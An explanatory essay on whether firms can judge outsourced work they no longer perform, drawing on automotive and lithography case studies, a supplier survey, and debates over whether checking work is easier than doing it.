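# Whether a firm can judge work it can no longer perform itself

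## What does a firm have to judge when others do the work?

A firm outsources when it pays another firm for work it might have done itself. In the 1990s companies such as IBM began to outsource design as well as manufacturing, and companies such as Boeing later outsourced innovation too, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* The buyer still has to say what it wants, choose a supplier and decide whether the result is good. People who run or study manufacturing firms disagree about how much a buyer must know to do this well, and whether it must be able to do the work itself.

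Half shafts connect the transmission to the wheels of a front-wheel-drive car. They work under high stress, are dangerous if they break, and contain precision joints that are hard to make. *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?* (Fine and Whitney, 1996) describes a large US car firm that makes half shafts for itself and also sells them to American and Japanese competitors. The American customer gives the supplier basic requirements, such as the torque the shaft must carry and how it attaches to neighboring parts. The Japanese customer also gives the supplier a highly detailed set of tests that the design must pass. It would never tell the supplier how to design the joints, but if a design fails a test, its engineers become very helpful. "They will lead us to find the answer they already know is right," said one of the supplier's design engineers, who explained that the customer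 makes similar shafts itself.

So two firms buy the same kind of part from the same supplier, and only one of them could say what had gone wrong with it. This is one engineer's account, and Fine and Whitney give no figures on whether the Japanese customer ended up with better shafts. The contrast does not seem to be a freak, though. Takeishi, in *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, cites a 1995 survey by Jeffrey Liker and colleagues in which about 22% of US subsystem suppliers complained that their customers lacked technical knowledge. About 9% of Japanese suppliers made the same complaint, and about 5% of Toyota's. (Most suppliers in every group did not complain, and a supplier may have its own reasons for finding a customer ignorant.)

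### The tasks of judging

The buyer first has to find out what the finished product should do for the people who will use it, and what that demands of the part. It then has to specify what the delegated work must achieve, in enough detail for someone else to carry it out. Asking for the best of everything is no substitute for a specification. Fine and Whitney mention a buyer of machine tools that demands "impossible" accuracy because it believes this will get it the highest quality even if the supplier misses the figure. They suspect that this buyer has a lot of money, limited engineering skill, or both.

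The buyer also has to decide who is qualified to bid, which means judging a firm before there is any work to look at, and then compare the bids, which are only promises. When the work arrives, the buyer verifies it by checking whether it meets its specification or its purpose. Work can meet one but not the other. For example, Toyota's specification for a drive shaft that it buys from outside covers vibration, but Whitney and Fine (2004) point out in *Is The Make/Buy Decision a Core Competence?* that the shaft is only one link in a chain that runs from the engine and its mounts through the transmission to the suspension, brakes and tires. The driver feels the noise and vibration of the whole chain, so the car can still hum even if the shaft passes its own test. Finally, if something fails, somebody has to diagnose the failure.

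A buyer may have to judge a finished part, a design or a supplier's account of a problem, and some of these are much harder to judge than others. The buyer can put a finished shaft on a test rig and see whether it breaks. A design that nobody has built yet is harder to judge, because an engineer has to predict from drawings and calculations how it will behave. A supplier's account of a problem is perhaps harder still. Suppose the supplier reports that a joint failed because the buyer's engine delivers more torque than the specification allowed for, or that the price cannot fall because the machining is slow. The buyer can use the rig to confirm that the joint broke, but not to check the explanation, and the supplier has an interest in which explanation the buyer believes. The Japanese customer's advantage in the half-shaft case lay mostly in judging this kind of account. Any buyer with the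 right test equipment could have seen that a shaft had failed, but it took a maker of shafts to lead the supplier to the remedy.

### The ladder of skills

Fine and Whitney rank the skills that a buyer might have, from the least demanding to the most:

1. identify qualified bidders
2. write a competent specification
3. evaluate bids
4. verify that the item meets the specification
5. improve a bid
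6. help the supplier technically
7. help the supplier with its operations
8. improve the item after receiving it
9. make the item in-house

The ranking is paired with a distinction between two kinds of dependence on a supplier. A firm depends on a supplier for capacity when it could make the item but buys it to save time, money, space or management attention. It depends on a supplier for knowledge when it needs the item but lacks the skill to make it. The Japanese half-shaft customer can do everything on the list, while Fine and Whitney interpret the American one as dependent on its supplier for knowledge.

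Any firm that outsources needs the skills at the bottom of the ladder, which are writing a competent specification, finding or developing a competent supplier, and confirming that the supplier has met the specification. Fine and Whitney say the crucial question is "what other in-house capabilities are needed in order to ..." In other words, they ask whether a firm can keep the skills on the fourth rung after losing those on the ninth.

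Fine and Whitney's answer is systems engineering, a practice best developed in aerospace. Engineers break the requirements for a whole product into requirements for its subsystems, then break those down further, until each piece is small enough to hand to someone. This answer is partly circular, because the skills they say systems engineering takes include the basic ones it was meant to explain, namely writing clear specifications, finding or creating suppliers who can meet them, and determining whether the suppliers have done so. They add skill in decomposition, which means seeing where a product will divide cleanly. They leave open whether an engineer can acquire or keep that skill without designing the pieces. When in doubt, they lean towards keeping technical capabilities inside the firm.

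The ladder is a useful way to lay out the problem, but Fine and Whitney measured nothing to establish the order of its rungs. That order could be disputed, since verifying a complicated item may well take more knowledge than improving a bid for a simple one. They call their views "somewhat speculative", an attempt to give structure to a wide variety of anecdotal observations, and close by saying that it "remains to be seen how much of it is true". Their open questions include how companies evaluate suppliers, compare bids and write specifications. They also ask whether a firm that stops doing the work can ever take it up again, which is still an open question in their lecture slides eight years later.

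### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

A firm can know a product in two different ways, which Henderson and Clark (1990) illustrate with a room fan in *Architectural Innovation*. Component knowledge is about one part, such as what makes a good electric motor, and includes the part's technology, cost and manufacture. Architectural knowledge is about how the parts link and work together as a whole, such as how the size of the motor and the dimensions of the blade affect how much air the fan moves. A maker of large ceiling fans that starts making small portable ones can use most of what it knows about motors and blades, but has to learn anew how they affect one another.

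How much the architectural kind matters depends on the product. In a modular product, the parts meet at standard interfaces, and engineers can design each part almost independently. In an integral product, they must design the parts to suit one another, because changing one affects others. *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (Ulrich, 1995) compares two trailers. In one, each part has a single job: a box keeps the weather off the cargo, a bed carries the load and springs hold the trailer up. In the other, the strips of material between slots in the shell act as the springs, so changing the shell may also change the suspension. Most products fall between these extremes.

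Someone who buys a loudspeaker for a home stereo can test it alone and expect it to work with the rest, but an aircraft maker cannot learn from a wing alone whether the aircraft will fly well. Fine and Whitney therefore think a firm is worst placed when it depends on a supplier for knowledge of an integral item, because it understands neither what it is buying nor how to fit it in, and may spend so much time on rework that the project fails.

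Carmakers' products are fairly integral, yet carmakers buy a great deal through black-box design, in which the buyer states requirements and the supplier does the detailed design. Both half-shaft customers buy in roughly this way, since even the Japanese one leaves the joints to the supplier. The term "black-box design" therefore describes who does the work, not what the buyer knows. Takeishi makes the general point that the way firms divide tasks need not match the way they divide knowledge. A carmaker can hand over the design of a part and still know how to design it, at least for a while.

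But people gain much of that knowledge, which is often hard to write down, by doing the work. This is called learning by doing. In the classic example, which *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics* relates, the engineer T. P. Wright reported in 1936 that the labor needed to build the Nth airframe falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), so the eighth airframe takes half the hours of the first. Whoever does the work gains the knowledge. After the Second World War, American consumer electronics firms began by sending the assembly of circuit boards to Japan. According to Fine and Whitney, the Japanese firms used what they learned from assembly to develop components and then whole products, and eventually displaced their customers.

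### Buyers who could, who once could, and who never could

Buyers on the same rung of the ladder may have different experience of the work. Some, like the Japanese half-shaft customer, could still do it themselves. Others used to do it but stopped. Their engineers may lose the skill through lack of practice, which is called skill decay, or may leave and take what they know with them. Still others never did the work.

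Toyota was in that last position with electronics. It had spun off its supplier Denso in 1949, when Denso made simple electrical parts such as heaters, and Denso developed its expertise in electronics afterwards. Japanese carmakers had seldom had trouble before when they bought work they did not do themselves. A carmaker might not know the details of a part's design and manufacture, but as long as the technology was close to its own, it understood the general principles and could usually tell whether a supplier's assessment of cost and quality was correct. Ahmadjian and Lincoln (1997), who give this account in *Changing Firm Boundaries in Japanese Auto Parts Supply Networks*, argue that carmakers lost this ability with advanced electronics. They needed it because they renegotiate prices with each supplier twice a year, based on their own detailed calculation of the supplier's costs, which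 they cannot do without understanding the process.

Toyota responded by starting to do the work itself. In 1988 it opened an electronics plant at Hirose, and it recruited electrical engineers until they made up a tenth of all its engineers. Ahmadjian and Lincoln (2000), in *Keiretsu, Governance, and Learning*, interviewed people at Toyota and Denso. Toyota engineers told them that Toyota's people had sometimes asked "silly or naïve questions" in negotiations with Denso, and that the discussions had since improved. Some engineers at the plant expected Toyota to scale down or close part of the operation once it had mastered the technology, since Toyota outsources what it "totally understands".

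The case is suggestive but not conclusive. The improvement is Toyota's own report. Better judgment was also not Toyota's only aim, since it suspected Denso of managing its cost information and wanted more bargaining power. And because Toyota hired specialists when it began production, nobody can say how much it learned from making parts and how much the new engineers already knew. Toyota (2019) later announced that it would transfer both the production and the development of electronic components to Denso on April 1, 2020. This broadly fits the engineers' prediction, but Toyota's stated reasons were Denso's expertise, speed and the removal of duplicate work, and it did not mention a lesson learned.

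### Two rival claims

One view is that judging takes less expertise than doing. On this view, a firm that understands its customers and its product as a whole can specify the parts, choose who makes them and test what comes back, so it can safely give up its knowledge of the components. Hewlett-Packard took roughly this view of its Kittyhawk disk drive in the early 1990s. According to Fine and Whitney, HP had decided that it could not afford to keep up with every technology in a disk drive. It set the requirements for size, storage and power consumption, designed the operating software and the read/write control system itself, and contracted out the design of the motor, platters, heads, arms and chips. Citizen Watch manufactured the drive. Fine and Whitney asked what would stop Citizen from gathering the same suppliers and going into the business alone. Insiders mostly answered that HP could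 see two years ahead what the market would demand and turn that into engineering specifications. HP felt safe because it depended on others only for component knowledge. It is unclear whether it was safe. Whitney and Fine remark of a disk drive made this way, with each major element from a different source, that the company "is no longer in this business". They do not say why, and firms leave businesses for many reasons unrelated to what their engineers know.

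The opposing view is that the ability to judge work comes from doing it and fades when the firm stops. Fine and Whitney support this view too, drawing on interviews and student internships. They report that companies that build their own manufacturing equipment are better at buying it, because they can specify what they need and evaluate suppliers on capability and price. Becker and Zirpoli (2017), in *How to Avoid Innovation Competence Loss in R&D Outsourcing*, warn that outsourcing research and development often damages a company's competence by removing opportunities to learn by doing, as Fiat experienced. Takeishi, who surveyed Japanese suppliers to find out whether a carmaker's knowledge improves the parts it buys, also thinks carmakers miss much of this learning when suppliers do the design.

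Both sides can accept the half-shaft story, since they agree that a firm that still makes shafts can judge them. They disagree about a firm that has stopped. If judging takes less expertise than doing the work, such a firm should keep writing good specifications and catching bad work for as long as it understands the whole product. If judging depends on practice, its specifications should slowly get worse, and its engineers may struggle to notice, because recognizing a poor specification takes the same knowledge as writing a good one.

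## Is checking work easier than doing it?

The view that a firm can stop doing work and still judge it rests on an idea many people find obvious, namely that checking an answer takes less effort than finding it. Arithmetic supplies a clean case. Most people who want two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051 will have to search. They might divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and they would fail 22 times before 83 went in exactly. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. (A person who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² can skip the search, because that equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The gap depends on what the solver knows as well as on the problem.)

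The gap between finding a number's prime factors and checking them widens as the number grows. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Recovering them is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference.

### What computer scientists know about the gap

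NP is, roughly, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. For example, the number 83 is a certificate for the problem "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve that quickly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they are, then finding an answer is quick wherever checking one is quick, and the asymmetry between finding and checking is much weaker than it looks.

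Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The question arose in 1971 and was still open in late November 2026, according to Maier's *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026). *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the usual reasons for the belief. Many people have looked for a quick way to solve the hardest problems in NP and failed, and a quick method for any one of them would yield quick methods for everything in NP. The post concedes that neither reason is a proof.

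Failure to find a fast algorithm became weaker evidence that none exists in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every setting of the switches takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. A better method might reduce the exponent, but it would still grow in proportion to n. In the new algorithm the exponent grows more slowly than that, roughly as n log log n / √(log n). Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this is nowhere near a quick method for all of NP. For example, it gives nothing new for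 the Traveling Salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps for n cities.

It does not make any real puzzle easier either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of the algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Results on the other side came the following month, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded this problem as a "warmup" to the main question since the late 1970s.

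So the worst-case gap between finding a solution and checking one remains unproved. This should matter little to a firm, because the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and the jobs a firm assigns have a definite size. The firm needs to know whether checking takes less work in practice.

### The everyday cases

In mathematics, checking a proof is often easier than finding one. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, a problem in number theory that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Ben Green of Oxford shortened the eight-page proof to five pages, which an expert can check in a few hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*.

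Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, thinks most people believe that checking work is easier than doing it because of everyday experience, not complexity theory. In comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an essay by John Wentworth, another researcher in the field, he said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also said he can tell that software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site is working. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, wants to build human oversight of AI on the same principle.

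These are good examples and cover a lot of what firms buy, but they are the ones that came readily to mind, so they may not be representative.

### Wentworth's objections

Wentworth thinks people who know some complexity theory have made a similar mistake. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it leaves out all the problems that are hard to check. If P and NP differ, that shows only that some easy-to-check problems are hard to solve, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

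His counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Suppose a checker could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. It would loop forever if the answer is "halts" and stop if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

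One of the commenters suggested a less exotic case that reverses the factoring example. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and say that 8,051 is the product of exactly two primes. Someone who sees only 8,051 has to factor it to check that claim, and would never manage it if the primes had 1,000 digits each. Checking is harder than making the claim here because only the maker starts with the factors.

Wentworth has another objection, which is not about computation and is closer to a firm's problem. Much of expertise is knowing what to ask and what to notice, and someone who lacks that knowledge for doing a job also lacks it for checking the job. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers household objects such as a keyboard, a desk chair and a refrigerator, and predicts that anyone who researched one in depth would usually find a flaw they had never noticed and would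 gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers do not notice the flaw, it does not affect what they buy, and the manufacturer has no reason to fix it.

It is unclear whether that is true of most goods. One commenter reported the opposite, having looked into popular products and mostly found clever features they would never have thought of. Settling the question would require researching many products in depth, and the discussion offers only a long argument about portable air conditioners. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues ran experiments on a related problem, choosing between experts. They found that telling people the correct answer after each choice improved their choices "only slowly and partially". That fits Wentworth's picture of buyers who do not know what to look for, although choosing an expert is different from inspecting a product.

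### What the critics replied

Christiano answered the halting example by pointing out that a buyer only has to check the program it accepts, not every possible program. A programmer who wants to satisfy the buyer will write a program that obviously halts, and the buyer can send back any program it can't understand. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.000001 inches tall, the buyer would need very precise instruments to measure it, but can just ask for a taller pile. Another commenter suggested that the buyer demand a proof along with the program, and return both if the proof is too hard to follow. This also answers the example of the two primes, since the maker has the factors and can hand them over.

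Wentworth replied that the halting example is a warning about adversaries. A checker that must handle any input is most vulnerable when someone chooses the inputs to defeat it. Sending unclear work back then offers little protection, because a deceptive supplier will look for work that seems clear to the buyer but is wrong.

Christiano thinks that flaws are hard to find but not hard to confirm. An attacker can hide a single weakness anywhere in a large program, so a defender has to look everywhere, but once somebody points the weakness out, others can quickly see it. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and thought that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once they were pointed out. Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that people would usually fail to notice a flaw that was hard to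 confirm, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare.

In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a peer-reviewed article that claimed to prove that P and NP differ. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, stated what was wrong with it in one sentence: the argument "makes an assumption about all possible SAT algorithms that is unwarranted". (SAT is the general form of 3-SAT. Computational Complexity (2025) linked to a reply by the article's authors without endorsing it.) The objection is short and the reviewers could have followed it, which seems to support Christiano. But it took two specialists to see that the assumption was there and that it mattered, and the reviewers, who presumably knew something about the subject, had approved the article.

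One commenter also noted that a buyer who can confirm and fix each flaw a critic reports still never learns that none remain. Wentworth similarly argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. That is a fair comparison of the two jobs, but it doesn't help a carmaker decide whether a steering part will hold.

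### Easier is not the same as easy

Much of this argument comes from confusing the claim that checking work is easier than doing it with the claim that checking work is easy. Swimming the English Channel, for example, is easier than swimming the Atlantic, but most people can do neither. Wentworth suspects that, underneath, Christiano believes checking is generally easy. One of Wentworth's critics denies this in *this is not a good characterization of Paul’s views* and says that Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

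Even experts can struggle to check a mathematical proof. In 1985 Fortnow, who had just started graduate school, spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, "I had nothing," he recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He later gave up on fully understanding some celebrated proofs, even after hearing talks by the people who wrote them, and trusted that others had read them properly. The outside experts to whom OpenAI sent its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis included Impagliazzo, who had helped to propose the hypothesis. He found the first version "completely unreadable", as 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, and the experts produced a more intelligible version before the announcement. Checking these proofs was surely easier than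 discovering them, but it still took some of the best-qualified people in the world, and not all of them managed it.

A firm that can still make a part should buy it if buying and checking it costs less than making it. It does not matter much if the checking is laborious. If the firm's engineers cannot follow a supplier's design, they can also work out their own and compare the two.

The theory includes that fallback. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem may ignore the certificate and solve it from scratch. One commenter used this against Wentworth to argue that checking can never be harder than doing, so long as the checker may choose what counts as a proof. The argument is sound, but it assumes the checker could have done the work, which isn't true of a firm whose engineers have stopped designing and lost the skill.

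To judge work it can no longer perform, a firm needs checking to be easy enough for its remaining staff, not just easier than doing the work. Suppose a design takes 10,000 hours of engineering, and a thorough review takes 500 hours from people who have designed similar things. Checking takes a twentieth of the time, but a firm that no longer employs such people still cannot do the review with its own staff.

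Christiano's advice to send back whatever one cannot check only partly protects the firm, because it works only if the buyer knows when it has not understood. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta*, a commenter distinguished work that leaves a reviewer unsure, which prompts a request for an explanation, from work that leaves the reviewer confident and mistaken. The commenter expected the second, dangerous kind to be rare with a good reviewer. That may well be right, but the two sides disagree about whether a firm that has stopped doing the work still has good reviewers. A buyer that understands less each year and returns everything it cannot follow will also end up with only the simplest designs, or with nothing.

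### Checking against the wrong specification

The factoring problem comes with a perfect specification: the two numbers must multiply to 8,051. Real work seldom comes with one, so somebody has to write the specification. If it is wrong, a supplier can meet it in full, and checking the work against it will not reveal the error.

University departments want to hire and promote good researchers, but the people who decide often cannot judge the research, so they count the papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) repeats a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count." Researchers have responded by publishing more papers, many of them barely good enough for a conference to accept. The deans' counts are accurate, but they don't measure whether the researchers have discovered anything.

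The asymmetry between checking and doing gives no reason to think that specifying is easy, and in some trades it seems to be as hard as the work itself. Suppose that a firm hires a contractor to write part of an app. Software exists that can prove that a program meets a formal specification. But stating what the firm wants in that formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program, according to one contribution to the discussion under Wentworth's essay, and that is if the firm understands what it wants well enough to state it. (Mathematicians face a milder version. A computer can check every step of a proof, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, as Szeider did for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.)

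Another commenter imagined a customer who gives a programmer vague criteria, discusses the result at length, and concludes that it is not what they wanted. Even then, the commenter said, the customer may or may not be able to say what they do want. This customer can check work well enough to recognize a bad result, but might still be unable to specify a good one. Complexity theory is little help with this problem. A further commenter observed that someone wondering which refrigerator would suit them best over the long run has nothing to compute until they can say what counts as best.

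A test can be too narrow even when the specification is right. Passing a test shows only that one shaft survived one set of conditions. The claim that shafts of this design are safe in all conditions covers every shaft the supplier will ever make, on every road and at every temperature and age. No number of passed tests can prove that claim, though a single failure would disprove it. Suppose a buyer tests 300 shafts picked at random and all survive. If one shaft in a hundred were bad, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the buyer can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a hundred would fail. To be as confident that fewer than one in a million would fail, the buyer would have to test about three million shafts, and the result would still hold only for the conditions on the test rig.

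The Instagram example has the same limit, because a user can see in a minute that the site is working but not that it is secure against every attacker. Theorists put problems whose "no" answers have short certificates in a class called co-NP, and "is this design safe in all conditions?" resembles those problems. A single failure is quick to check, but a buyer who is told that there are no failures may have nothing comparable to check.

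### When checking is cheap

Sometimes, however, even a sweeping claim has a short proof. Cook mentions optimization problems, in which finding the best plan may take a large computer but a phone can confirm that no plan is better. Suppose a workshop earns $3 on each chair and $2 on each stool, and has time to assemble four pieces of furniture and wood for at most three chairs. A consultant recommends three chairs and one stool, for a profit of $11, and says no plan earns more. The owner can confirm this without trying the alternatives or knowing how the consultant found the plan. The profit in dollars on any plan is twice the number of pieces plus the number of chairs, so it can never exceed 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

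A buyer can sometimes make sure certificates exist by limiting what it will accept. As a commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out, many websites do not let users submit raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation that cannot do much damage, though this limits what users can make. An engineering firm could similarly accept only materials and joints that its own people know how to analyze, but it would give up whatever a supplier might have achieved with unfamiliar ones.

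Easy checking also requires a complete specification, because a certificate shows only that the work meets the written requirements. The workshop owner could have proof that the chairs meet every one of them and still have customers return the chairs because they wobble.

Checking is also easier when faults appear quickly and can be traced to their source. A shaft that is too weak breaks on the test rig the same afternoon, but one that corrodes may last eight years, and by then the buyer has ordered many more. Faults are especially hard to trace in a product with many parts. The discussion under *My AI Model Delta* describes a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When the product fails, the person who made the "backup yellow connector widget" cannot tell, even in hindsight, whether that part was to blame, because finding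 out would be a large project of its own. If each worker gets the part right 99% of the time, the product will work only about 37% of the time, so the company will often face this problem.

Lastly, checking is easier when nobody is hiding the faults, though this matters less where the other conditions hold. A liar cannot pass off a wrong factorization of 8,051, for example, because one multiplication exposes any wrong answer. Deception works better where the specification has gaps or faults take years to appear. Even an honest supplier's engineers will put their effort into passing the test if payment depends on it, and the qualities that nobody tests will tend to suffer.

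A buyer can easily check the strength of a car's half shaft. It is harder to check for a hum, because the car can still hum after the shaft has passed its own test, and the hum may not appear until somebody drives the finished car. To specify the shaft well enough to prevent the hum, the buyer has to know how the shaft and the parts around it affect one another.

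## Is it enough to know how the parts fit together?

A buyer needs architectural knowledge to specify a half shaft that will not make the car hum. It is less clear whether the buyer also needs component knowledge, such as how to machine the joints inside the shaft. A typical passenger car has more than 30,000 components, according to Takeishi, and no carmaker can stay expert in all of them. One proposal is therefore for a firm to keep the architectural knowledge and leave knowledge of each part to its supplier. Fiat tried this, and Hewlett-Packard relied on a similar idea for its Kittyhawk disk drive.

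### The argument from standard interfaces

The proposal makes most sense for modular products. Tuna, Brusoni and Schulze (2019), in *Architectural knowledge generation*, trace the argument through a long line of research. Once designers have settled an interface, such as the shape of a plug and the signals that pass through it, the teams on either side no longer need to understand one another's work, so they can belong to different firms. Henderson and Clark give the example of a telephone manufacturer, which needed no new architectural knowledge to the extent that it could replace an analog dialing device with a digital one without changing anything else.

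Some researchers go further and argue that engineers learn more about the architecture when they are not also responsible for the components. Work on components brings results sooner, so it tends to displace work on the architecture. Tuna and colleagues saw this at a company they call Incuba, which makes sterile incubators for the pharmaceutical industry. Customers' orders had to be ready in 10 to 14 months, and projects meant to rethink the whole product kept shrinking to suit current customers.

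But a standard interface only covers the effects its designers thought of and could afford to control. Incuba's incubators had three modules: a chamber, a unit that created the right conditions inside it, and a filter that kept contaminants out. Fully standardizing the interfaces would have been too expensive, given the physics and what the firm knew, so the modules still affected one another in ways the interfaces did not cover. Incuba's engineers stuck to conservative designs because a change to one module might ruin the performance of the whole incubator.

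Firms that assemble complicated systems also seem reluctant to rely on interfaces alone. Takeishi cites case studies of aircraft engines and chemical plants by Stefano Brusoni and Andrea Prencipe, who found that the firms putting these systems together knew about more technologies than they used in their own work. (This shows what the firms chose to know, which may be more than they needed.)

### The machines that looked like copies

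Makers of chip-printing equipment learned that architectural knowledge matters a great deal and can badly mislead. To print a circuit, a chip manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light on it through a mask that carries the pattern. A machine called an aligner positions the mask over the wafer and holds both in place. Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people in this industry and collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986. The core technologies changed little in that time, but the way the parts worked together changed four times, and each time a newcomer took the lead.

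In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. Contact can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer, so the next machines, called proximity aligners, held the mask a small distance away. Contact aligners already had a mechanism that set a gap, but it only separated the mask from the wafer while the machine lined them up, and its accuracy hardly mattered. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to precisely control the mask's height and keep it precisely parallel to the wafer while the light is on. How well it does this depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

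Kasper sold its new aligner with a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. When customers complained that it was inaccurate, Kasper blamed many of the problems on errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners. Then Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned mechanism. A team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria Kasper used for its own machines and called it "merely a copy". Canon eventually took 67% of proximity aligner sales and Kasper 8%, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

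Later leaders made similar mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how each component of a rival technology would improve, but did not foresee what the improved components would do together. GCA, which overtook Perkin-Elmer, called Nikon's new machine a copy of GCA's. GCA had 55% of sales in its own generation of machines but 12% in the next, where Nikon had 70%.

Kasper's team was judging somebody else's finished work, as a buyer does, but it had the advantages of practice, because its own firm designed and built aligners and had improved them steadily for years. Its knowledge of how the parts fitted together in the older machine misled it. The case therefore supports the idea that a judge needs architectural knowledge above all, but it counts against relying on the architectural knowledge a firm already has. It also counts against the view that doing the work is enough to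 keep one's judgment sound. Henderson and Clark reconstructed these events largely from interviews years later, and they note that Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and frequent changes of top management.

These firms designed their own machines, but some of them bought the lenses. Kapoor and Adner (2012), in *What Firms Make vs. What They Know*, point out that three of the four changes altered how the lens worked with the other parts. Canon, which made its own lenses, remained an important competitor throughout, while many firms that bought theirs left the industry. This might mean a firm needs to know how a part itself works to cope when the way that part works with others changes, though the pattern comes from a handful of firms.

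A later episode in the same industry seems to suggest the opposite. According to Taji and Enami (2023), the Dutch company ASML took over Nikon's dominant position by prioritizing system design, while outsourcing all its components. But they also found that the division of knowledge did not match the division of labor. ASML may have known a good deal about parts it did not make, so it is not a clean example of a firm that knows only the architecture.

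### What nine suppliers thought of their customers

Takeishi tested the proposal more directly. In 1997, nine Japanese suppliers of car parts each picked one recent black-box project for each of several carmakers, for a total of 45. The parts were for engines, brakes, chassis, bodies and electrical systems, and the suppliers had made about three-quarters of the detailed drawings. The person in charge of each project filled in a questionnaire. One advantage of asking suppliers is that they make the same kind of part for several carmakers, so they can compare the carmakers.

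The respondents rated the carmaker's engineers on 18 kinds of knowledge, from 1 (much less than the supplier's engineers) to 5 (much more). Takeishi used a statistical procedure to sort these items into two groups, based on which ratings tended to go together. Fifteen items were about the part itself, including its materials, durability, manufacturing process and costs. The other three were about how the part fits with neighboring parts, how it works with them, and how easily the carmaker can install it on the assembly line. Takeishi used the average of the first group to measure component knowledge and the average of the second to measure architectural knowledge. The respondents also rated the finished design on 13 points, such as performance, cost, weight and coordination with other parts.

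Raw ratings like these are hard to compare because a brake maker may rate more generously than a lamp maker, or may just design better parts. Takeishi therefore subtracted each supplier's average from its ratings. If a supplier rates the knowledge of its five customers at 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, the average is 3 and the ratings become +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1. A harsher supplier that gave 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 would get the same results. Takeishi then tested whether a supplier produces its better designs for the customers it considers more knowledgeable than the rest.

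On the whole, more knowledge went with better design in Takeishi's regressions. They hold constant how early and thoroughly the carmaker and supplier solved problems together, how often they visited each other, how much the supplier depended on the carmaker for sales, whether the carmaker owned shares in it, how much the supplier used computer-aided design, and whether the technology was new to the supplier. The coefficients here come from an earlier draft of the study and may differ a little from the final ones. One extra point of knowledge went with 0.297 extra points of design quality (standard error 0.137). When Takeishi entered the two kinds of knowledge separately, the coefficient was 0.173 for architectural knowledge (standard error 0.081) and 0.115 for component knowledge (standard error 0.095). Only the architectural coefficient was statistically significant.

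A supplier's sales manager similarly said in an interview that a part sometimes turns out better for one carmaker than for another because it has to work well with the parts around it, and making parts work together is the carmaker's expertise, not the supplier's.

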